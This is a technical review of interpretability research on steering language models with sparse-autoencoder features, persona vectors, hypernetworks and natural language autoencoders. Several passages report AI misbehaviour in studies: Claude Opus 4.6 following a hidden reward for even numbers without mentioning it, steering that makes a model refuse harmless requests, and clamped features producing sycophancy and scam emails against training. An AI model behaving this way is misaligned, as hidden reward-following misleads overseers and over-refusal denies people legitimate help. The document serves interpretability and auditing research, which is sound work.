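The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features or large values, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The dictionary has far more entries than the activation has dimensions, so without the second term it could rebuild the same activation in many ways. The penalty favours descriptions that use only a few entries, and researchers hope that these entries match concepts. Some newer SAEs enforce sparsity through the activation function instead. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

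Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### What clamping a feature does

To steer with a feature, a researcher can clamp it, which means fixing its value at a chosen number $\alpha$. Since the reconstruction is imperfect, Templeton and colleagues also keep the error, $e = x - \hat x$, and add it back after the edit. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the same procedure. In the notation used here, the original activation is

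$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\, d_j + f_i(x)\, d_i + e,$$

and the edited one is

$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(x)\, d_j + \alpha\, d_i + e.$$

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

$$x' - x = (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i.$$

Clamping a feature is therefore the same as adding a vector along the feature's direction, with a length equal to the change in the feature's value. The other features' terms and the error cancel, so the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct stays unchanged.

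Suppose an activation is (1.7, 2.0) and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. Feature A has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the value 2, and feature B has the direction (0, 1) and the value 1. The reconstruction is (1.6, 2.2), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.2). Clamping A to 5 changes the reconstruction to (4, 4), and adding the error gives (4.1, 3.8). We can get the same result more directly by adding the increase in A's value times its direction to the original activation, since (1.7, 2.0) + 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.1, 3.8).

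A clamp adjusts to the feature's value at each token, unlike a steering vector of fixed length. It adds the full $\alpha d_i$ where the feature is inactive and nothing where the feature already has the value $\alpha$. Clamping to zero removes the feature where it is present and leaves other tokens unchanged.

Leaving out the error term changes the activation even if nobody edits a feature. In the example, the model would receive (1.6, 2.2) instead of (1.7, 2.0). *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines its edit without the error term, so its results combine the effect of the feature with that of an imperfect reconstruction. In Sonnet, leaving out the term could discard up to 35% of the variance at every token.

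### Finding a feature for a concept

The features in a trained dictionary have no labels. To label one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature has its highest values, and read them or ask another language model to summarise what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues checked four such labels by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 passages per feature fitted the label. Passages with high values nearly always fitted, but those with low values fitted less well, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked features that were easy to interpret, and they found it harder to measure how often a feature is inactive when its concept is present.

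To find features for a concept, a researcher can enter a phrase and see which features respond. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in Sonnet included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks in general. To narrow the list, Templeton and colleagues kept features that were active on a whole set of related prompts and inactive on contrasting ones. They also looked at the nearest neighbours of features they already knew.

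These methods often choose features poorly. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of the failures of SAE steering to a high error rate in labelling. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature received the label "baseball" if its activity across posts predicted that tag. Features chosen this way steered considerably better than random features with their standard labels.

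A concept may also be spread over several features. A single feature for San Francisco in Sonnet's smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the next one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting. Someone who amplifies only one of the eleven may get only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features that best match a behaviour statistically is suboptimal for steering, and that adding related split features can help.

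### Features that detect and features that produce

Even a correct label describes only when a feature is active, which may differ from the feature's effect. The encoder detects the feature along $w_i$, but clamping it changes the activations along $d_i$, and the training loss has no term for the model's output.

Templeton and colleagues found that, for one prompt, a feature's activity was a poor guide to its effect on Sonnet's output. They asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then turned off each active feature in turn and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effects but ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.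 Attribution, a gradient-based estimate that circuit researchers also use, identified eight of those ten. Templeton and colleagues describe the prompt as somewhat cherry-picked.

Arad and colleagues turned the distinction into a score. They first use the logit lens, which treats a feature's direction as if it were the model's final vector and lists the 20 tokens it would favour most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they run the model on "In my experience,", turn the feature up strongly, and find the token on the list that now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

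$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers turned it up far enough to have any clear effect, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The first feature seems to record which word the model has read, and the second promotes a word for it to write.

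Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In a sample of 100 features per layer from two sizes of Gemma 2, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and features in the last third mostly had high output scores. Arad and colleagues then steered with the features and counted how many tokens from each feature's list appeared in a short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random did not significantly change the average.

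Some of this gain comes from the score and the test counting the same 20 tokens. But the filter also raised ratings from a separate language-model judge on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, so the overlap doesn't explain all of it. The score probably favours concepts that a few words can signal. A feature for flattery could change a whole reply without making any one word much more likely, and features in the middle layers, which scored low on both measures, may include many like this. In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, the output score added only a little once the labels were good.

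### The Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations

The best-known demonstrations used features from Sonnet's middle layer. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its maximum made the model extravagantly praise someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Clamping a feature for scam emails made it write one, which its training would normally have prevented.

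A feature for errors in code gives stronger evidence that a label can capture a feature's role, because the researchers tested it by turning it both up and down. It was active on misspelt variables, division by zero and invalid inputs in several programming languages, but not on typing errors in English prose. When they turned the feature up, the model reported an error message for code that had no bug. When they turned it far down on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. With the feature still turned down and a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, though this result depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

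Templeton and colleagues also compared features with steering vectors made from the one or two positive and negative examples they had used to find each feature. The vector worked about as well as the feature in two of seven cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. However, they had chosen cases in which the feature was already known to work, and they note that vectors made from more examples may work as well as features or better. Nearly all of this evidence consists of selected examples. They usually had to push a feature outside its observed range to get an interesting effect, and at around 100 times its maximum the text collapsed into repetition.

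### Steering against social bias

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 of Sonnet's features on standard sets of questions. The features concerned subjects such as gender, age, political views and neutrality. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy changed little for any feature between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, gives an example with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered both "he" and "she". At strength 5, it chose "she" and explained that nursing had historically been a female-dominated field. At strength 12, it rambled about schoolteachers.

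Within the usable range, some features did roughly what their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for multiple perspectives lowered the score for age bias by 17% and the score for disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. Others had effects their labels didn't suggest. As the strength of "gender bias awareness" rose from −5 to 5, measured gender bias rose by 10%, perhaps because the model focused more on gender. Age bias rose by 13%, although the feature isn't especially active on text about age.

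The off-target effects could be larger than the intended ones. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs changed it by only 3.9. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from the labels which feature would move opinions on immigration most.

Some of these side effects may reflect associations in the model rather than a fault in the features, since prompts had similar side effects. According to Durmus, the model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to support abortion rights and 51% of the time when told to oppose abortion. The study covered 29 features out of millions and measured effects only with multiple-choice questions. It also applied steering both while the model read the question and while it answered, which may have blurred the effects.

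*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar drawback in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Steering made the model refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so extra refusals could not explain the lower scores.

### Circuits made of features

A dictionary of features can also help locate the parts of a model that cause a behavior. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They treated each feature at each token position, along with the SAE's reconstruction error at each site, as a part of the model that they could patch or remove. With the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", for example, they measured how much patching a feature changes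 the probability of "are" relative to "is". There are too many features to patch one by one, so they estimated the effects with gradients, kept the features and connections with large estimates, and called the result a sparse feature circuit.

On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favors the features, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. When the researchers removed the error terms from the residual stream, performance dropped severely. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they annotated a simple circuit by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, but they could interpret it. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others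 detect the start of the clause that separates the subject from the verb, and later ones promote the matching verb form.

Marks and colleagues used such a circuit in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by detecting gender alone. They then examined the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. The table shows the results on biographies balanced for gender. A classifier that did not use gender would score about 50% in the second column.

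| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The neurons did worse even though the researchers selected them using balanced data, which SHIFT never used. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so the researchers could not choose them by what they represented. This is good evidence that features can make a located part of a model easier to edit, at least in a very small model. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to show more, because features for particular words are enough to remove the bias. Words such as "she" usually reveal gender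 in a biography, but many concepts researchers would like to remove have no such obvious markers.

### Gaps, errors and unstable dictionaries

Even Sonnet's largest dictionary lacks features for some concepts the model knows. The model could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in text. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million, because around 65% of its 34 million entries were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Several broader features may together identify a borough that has no feature of its own, but then there is no single value to clamp.

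Adding an SAE's reconstruction error back during steering protects the model's behaviour, but an unknown part of the concept may remain in that error after a researcher sets the concept's feature to zero. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error was only 1–15% of the variance, yet the model could not do the agreement tasks well without it.

Training twice on the same data gives different dictionaries, which is a more serious problem for the idea that features are natural units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers from which training starts. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared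 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model uses.

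In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This may be partly because their dictionaries were half the size of those for Pythia-160M, since Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller dictionaries. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation.

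Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region along different directions. This may not matter much for steering, because a user who wants to change a letter's tone can use any direction that works, from any dictionary. It matters more to a researcher who claims that a particular feature is a unit of the model's computation, since another run might have divided the same region differently.

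Researchers have begun to make dictionaries more consistent across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built one from the features that recurred most often, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) drops the linear encoder and finds the best sparse combination of features for each activation separately, which substantially improves agreement between runs on language and vision models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that independent runs must agree if they have all recovered the true concepts, but they could also agree because they share the same mistake.

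## The case for steering from a description in words

A feature dictionary may lack the concept a user wants to steer. Sonnet's, for example, lacked features for many London boroughs. Circuits have to be searched for before anyone can use them. Some researchers think that anyone who can describe a concept in ordinary language should be able to get an intervention from the description, without a search. A description can name any borough, and it can express combinations, such as "friendly but never jokes", that probably match no single feature or head. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that changing a description takes a few words, while patching requires a second prompt.

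A user could also put the description in the prompt, which needs no access to activations. Sun and colleagues developed HyperSteer partly because models can stop following instructions in a prompt, and users can get them to ignore those instructions. *SKILL2STEER* (2026), which converts written descriptions of a skill into activation shifts, adds that keeping a document in the prompt increases the computation needed for every query. A prompt also affects the whole computation, whereas an edit at one layer lets a researcher test how the later layers respond to one particular change.

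### From a description to contrasting prompts

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, stresses that the method needs only a description of the trait, because a language model prepares the contrasting material that researchers used to write by hand. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applied the method to a small Llama model in four steps:

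1. Claude Haiku 3.5 writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it.
2. The Llama model answers a set of questions under every prompt, giving 400 responses, and the researchers save its activations.
3. The researchers keep a response to an encouraging prompt only if its rating for the trait is above 50, and a response to a discouraging prompt only if its rating is below 50. This removes cases where the model ignored its instructions.
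4. They average the activations over the tokens of each response and then over each group of responses, and subtract one average from the other.

In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x),$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the responses with and without the trait, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over response $x$.

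The procedure is easy to repeat. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic". It also doesn't depend much on which model writes the prompts, although *PERSONA* (2026) got slightly better vectors when larger models wrote them.

However, the subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups, whether or not the description mentions it. Suppose one coordinate of an activation tracks formality and another tracks reply length. If the formal replies average (4, 3) and the informal ones average (1, 1), the vector is (3, 2), and adding it will make the model's letters longer as well as more formal.

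The method also requires a model that can and will act out the description. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits on two open models. In Qwen3-8B, steering clearly strengthened 28 traits, added little to 24 that were already strong, and failed on one. In gpt-oss-20b, the counts were 18, 29 and 5. The remaining trait was "evil", for which gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples, so there was nothing to average. A vector extracted from a fine-tuned copy of the model did work when added to the original.

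A more serious doubt is whether a vector made from a description of a trait changes what a model does or only how it describes itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards or away from taking risks. The models answered two personality questionnaires and played two games, turning over cards and inflating a balloon, in which going further raises both the reward and the risk of losing it. The researchers counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

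Steering vectors made from descriptions of risk-takers, including one made by the persona-vector method, changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed play in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors made from the model's own choices in a game changed play in all 16 combinations but had little effect on questionnaire answers. When applied to the other game, they kept only 7% of their effect.

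Vectors from direct instructions, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", seemed to do better, changing both the answers and the play. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of these vectors that reflected surface cues, such as a preference for large quantities, only 32% of the effect on play remained. This is the same problem as with the longer letters. Risk-taking is only one trait, and the gap between words and behaviour may be smaller for traits such as formality, where the wording of a reply is the behaviour.

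### Training a network to write the vector

Persona vectors need a new set of responses for every trait. HyperSteer avoids this with a hypernetwork, a network whose output becomes part of another network. Sun and colleagues begin with a copy of the model they want to steer, remove its later layers, and train it to read descriptions. A small MLP converts the copy's final vector, at the last token of the description, into a steering vector $\Delta$. They add $\Delta$ to the original model's activations $h$ and compare the steered reply with an example reply that shows the concept. If $x$ is the user's prompt and $y$ the example reply, training minimises

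$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x;\; h + \Delta).$$

The loss is low when the steered model gives each token of the example reply a high probability. Training updates only the hypernetwork, not the steered model's weights.

Sun and colleagues built three versions. One reads only the description, so it gives the same vector for every prompt. Another reads the description followed by the user's prompt. The third also has attention layers that read the steered model's activations on that prompt, and it performed best, even on descriptions it had not seen in training. Its vector for "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" varies with the prompt, so researchers could not call any single direction the model's representation of C++.

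HyperSteer doesn't need an SAE dictionary once it is trained, but its roughly 16,000 training descriptions came from the labels of SAE features for Gemma 2. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of these labels limits the quality of the concepts. A user can type any description, but the network may perform poorly on descriptions unlike the labels.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, question whether a single push is the right kind of edit. Their system, FLAS, moves an activation in several small steps and recomputes the direction before each one. A network $v$ receives the current activation, the time $t$ and the description $c$, and returns a velocity. With $N$ steps and a total time $T$, the update is

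$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v\!\left(h_k, \frac{kT}{N}, c\right).$$

The total time $T$ acts as the steering strength. If the velocity were always the same vector $\delta$, the steps would add up to $T\delta$, which is ordinary steering. But the velocity can change along the way. For example, with $T = 2$ and $N = 2$, an activation at (0, 0) might first move by (1, 0) and then, from its new position, by (0, 1), ending at (1, 1). Each token position follows its own path.

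FLAS uses the first two layers of the steered model to encode the description. An attention layer lets every token position attend to the encoded description, and a second attention layer and an MLP then compute the velocity. Jin and colleagues train this network on example replies, as in HyperSteer, but vary $T$ at random so that users can choose the steering strength later. They also penalise the network for giving different concepts similar velocities.

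To find out which parts of the system matter, Jin and colleagues removed them one at a time and scored the replies from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The full system scored 1.015 on new descriptions. Without attention to the description it scored 0.109, so the steering clearly depended on the words. With one step instead of three it scored 0.837, which is some evidence that steering in a single straight line is too simple. The researchers still chose the layer themselves, because the description does not select it. They used layer 20, although layer 10 did about as well (1.044) and layer 15 slightly worse (0.946).

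### Using words to direct a patch

A description can also control a patch. DAS, the method that learns a subspace to patch, leaves the researcher to choose the token position. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a hypernetwork to choose both the position and the subspace from a phrase such as "the country of a city". Given the prompts "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it works as follows:

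1. The hypernetwork reads the phrase and, through attention layers, the target model's activations on both prompts.
2. It scores every pairing of a token in one prompt with a token in the other, along with the option of leaving a token alone. Here it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It computes a vector $u$ from the phrase and uses it to turn a shared set of directions $R'$ into a set for this concept, $R = R'(I - 2uu^\top / u^\top u)$. The operation is a reflection, so directions at right angles to one another stay that way.
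4. It patches those directions as DAS does, copying their values from the "Paris" activation into the "nna" activation.

The model then completes "Vienna is in" with "France". The patch should not change Vienna's other attributes, such as its language. RAVEL, a benchmark for such edits, averages the share of patches that change the intended attribute and the share that leave other attributes unchanged. HyperDAS, using a separate network for each kind of entity, scored 84.7 on Llama 3 8B. An earlier method that always patches the last token of the name scored 76.0.

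The researchers worried that such a flexible network might insert the answer into the model instead of finding where the model stores it. For instance, it could learn to patch an effective position only when the prompt is about the attribute in the phrase, and otherwise do nothing. It would then score highly without isolating the country. They therefore hid the part of the prompt that identifies the attribute. They also penalised the network for copying one token's activation into many positions.

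One result suggests that these precautions were not enough. If the network had found where the model stores a city's country, it should read from and write to the same place, but the successful version usually read from the last token of a name and wrote to the second-last. When the researchers made the network treat the two prompts alike, its score fell to 76.9, hardly better than the earlier method's. Most of the improvement therefore depended on reading from one place and writing to another, which one would expect if the network had learned an effective way to edit the model rather than where the model stores the country.

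HyperDAS shows that steering from a description in words is compatible with locating, because it uses the description to do part of the locating. The researcher still supplies two prompts and chooses a layer.

### Editing a description of an activation

With an NLA, one model, the verbalizer, describes an existing activation in words. The user edits that description instead of writing one from scratch, and a second model, the reconstructor, converts the edited text back into an activation.

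Both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation takes the place of that token's usual vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned map converts its final vector into a reconstruction. If $z$ is the description that the verbalizer writes for an activation $h$, training minimises the average squared error

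$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. To judge the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compute the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations differ from their average by a mean squared distance of 0.5 and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

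The two copies cannot do this at first, so the researchers start by training them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't require a description to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could have developed a private code. Editing the words would then have unpredictable effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

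To steer, they reconstruct an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and take the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Using the difference between the two reconstructions probably removes much of the error they share, and it keeps any part of $h$ that the description didn't capture.

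Starting from an existing description of an activation may be essential. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a reconstructor for Gemma 3 only the short labels of SAE features, which were not descriptions of particular activations. The resulting vectors almost always matched the features' directions very poorly. The test was informal, and they suspect that their method is missing a step, but for now NLAs work better for editing an existing description than for turning a short phrase into a direction.

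### A rhyme and a reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried two edits on Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, the model completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and added the resulting vector at the line break only. When the vector was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some failures were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

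In the second experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's descriptions of the activation at the end of that line and changed "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the vectors from five descriptions, added the result at that one token, and repeated the process ten times. The model gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

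The reward edit is better evidence than the rhyme edit that a description captures something the model uses. In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely, as a feature with a high output score does. In the reward experiment, the edit replaced one word with another, and neither was a possible answer. To get from a penalty on even numbers to an answer such as 37, the model had to use the altered information to choose a number.

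Even so, the experiment doesn't establish that the model came to represent a penalty. Without the line of code, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number, as the user asked. A vector that only erased the reward would produce the same change as one that turned it into a penalty. A random vector is unlikely to erase the reward, so a comparison with random vectors would not distinguish these two explanations. An edit that moved the model away from its default answer would be more convincing. The setting is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not replicate the experiment on Anthropic's public service.

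Vitenko ran a better-controlled test on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which often interrupts its solutions to math problems with expressions of doubt. He edited the NLA's description of the activation at a paragraph break so that it predicted either doubt or a normal continuation, and added the resulting vector once, at low strength. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
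|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had its intended effect where the behavior had room to change, and the random vector did little in either place. But the edit for doubt inserted the sentence "Wait, let me double-check that", and Vitenko detected doubt by looking for words such as "Wait", so his result has the same weakness as the rhyme result. He also notes that he did not test whether the NLA's description was necessary or whether the inserted sentences would have worked just as well in generic text.

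Both experiments on Opus 4.6 depended on choosing a location. For the reward, the researchers picked a token where the model strongly encoded the information. The NLA could edit only the layer they had trained it on, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The choice of location can determine whether an edit works. Replacing the whole activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had found that the model plans the rhyme.

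### When the description is wrong

NLAs confabulate, producing false claims in the same confident tone as true ones. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description quoting "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain those words. A critic may reasonably ask what a researcher learns by editing a partly invented description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average,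 so deletion is a weak test of any single claim. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and confirm what they find by other methods.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Researchers most want to use steering to test claims about what the model believes or plans, which cannot be checked this way.

The training method may be one cause of the false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the loss doesn't penalise a false addition that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If "a Korean chronicle" and the name of one particular chronicle lead to the same activation, training doesn't push the verbalizer towards the vaguer phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction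 in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. It limited the increase by training descriptions to distinguish whole distributions of activations instead of recovering a single one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reduced false claims with a set of extensions, but warns that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

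Confabulation harms steering less than it harms reading. An invented detail, such as a white jacket, appears in both the original and the edited description, so most of its influence should cancel when one is subtracted from the other. But successful steering is weaker evidence for the description than it seems, because the reconstructor converts any text into a vector, and editing a false claim may still change the output. To show that the original description was true, a researcher would need to compare the edit with the same edit made to a false description, which is close to the test that Vitenko left out.

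### Checking a direction by running the model

A 2026 method replaces descriptions with examples that anyone can check. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction $v$. For a text $x$, the reward is the highest cosine similarity between $v$ and the activation at any of its tokens:

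$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big).$$

The score comes from running the model under study on the text, without a second network for reconstruction or a judge. Running the model shows whether a sample letter activates a direction, whereas a mistake in describing the direction as "formality" may go unnoticed. In the example of the longer letters, if the texts that activate the vector are long but casual, the contrasting prompts have captured something other than formality.

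De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested their system on steering vectors for 334 known concepts. The system was not trained on steering vectors. When shown eight of the system's texts, a language-model judge picked the right concept from ten candidates 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% for NLA descriptions and 61.4% for the best matches from a corpus of 10 million tokens. For 119 vectors that represent behaviours, the system scored 83.7% and the NLA 85.7%.

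Its examples are reliable but narrow. Training rewards the single best text, so the system tends to repeat one way of activating a direction. When another model used these examples to describe SAE features, its descriptions matched only 38% of the passages that activated the features, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus text. For about 11% of features, eight attempts usually produced no text that activated the feature. Many of these failures involved features that were rare or depended on position, such as position in a list or table.

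Running the model on a text also checks only what activates a direction, which can differ from what adding the direction does, as Arad and colleagues found for SAE features. For the 334 concepts, the judge recognised the concept from texts that activated the vector in 95.8% of cases, but from the model's steered output in only 85.6%.

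## The case for returning to individual neurons

The difference between what activates a direction and what the direction does also matters for neurons. The older case against neurons is mostly that unrelated inputs can activate the same one. In 2026, several groups instead studied what neurons add to the residual stream and found it easier to interpret. If they are right, researchers can locate a neuron, change it and understand the change without first training an SAE or an NLA.

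### A steering vector with a condition attached

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), following earlier work by Geva and colleagues, writes it as

$$y = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the vector that the MLP reads and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The key $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ is active, and the value $v_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Both belong to the model's weights, so they stay the same for every input.

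Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because what it adds depends on the MLP's input. Suppose a neuron has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the output vector (0, 0.5), and $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero. If the MLP's input is (2, 1), the neuron's activation is 2 and it adds (0, 1). If the input is (−2, 1), the neuron adds nothing. An ordinary steering vector would add (0, 1) in both cases.

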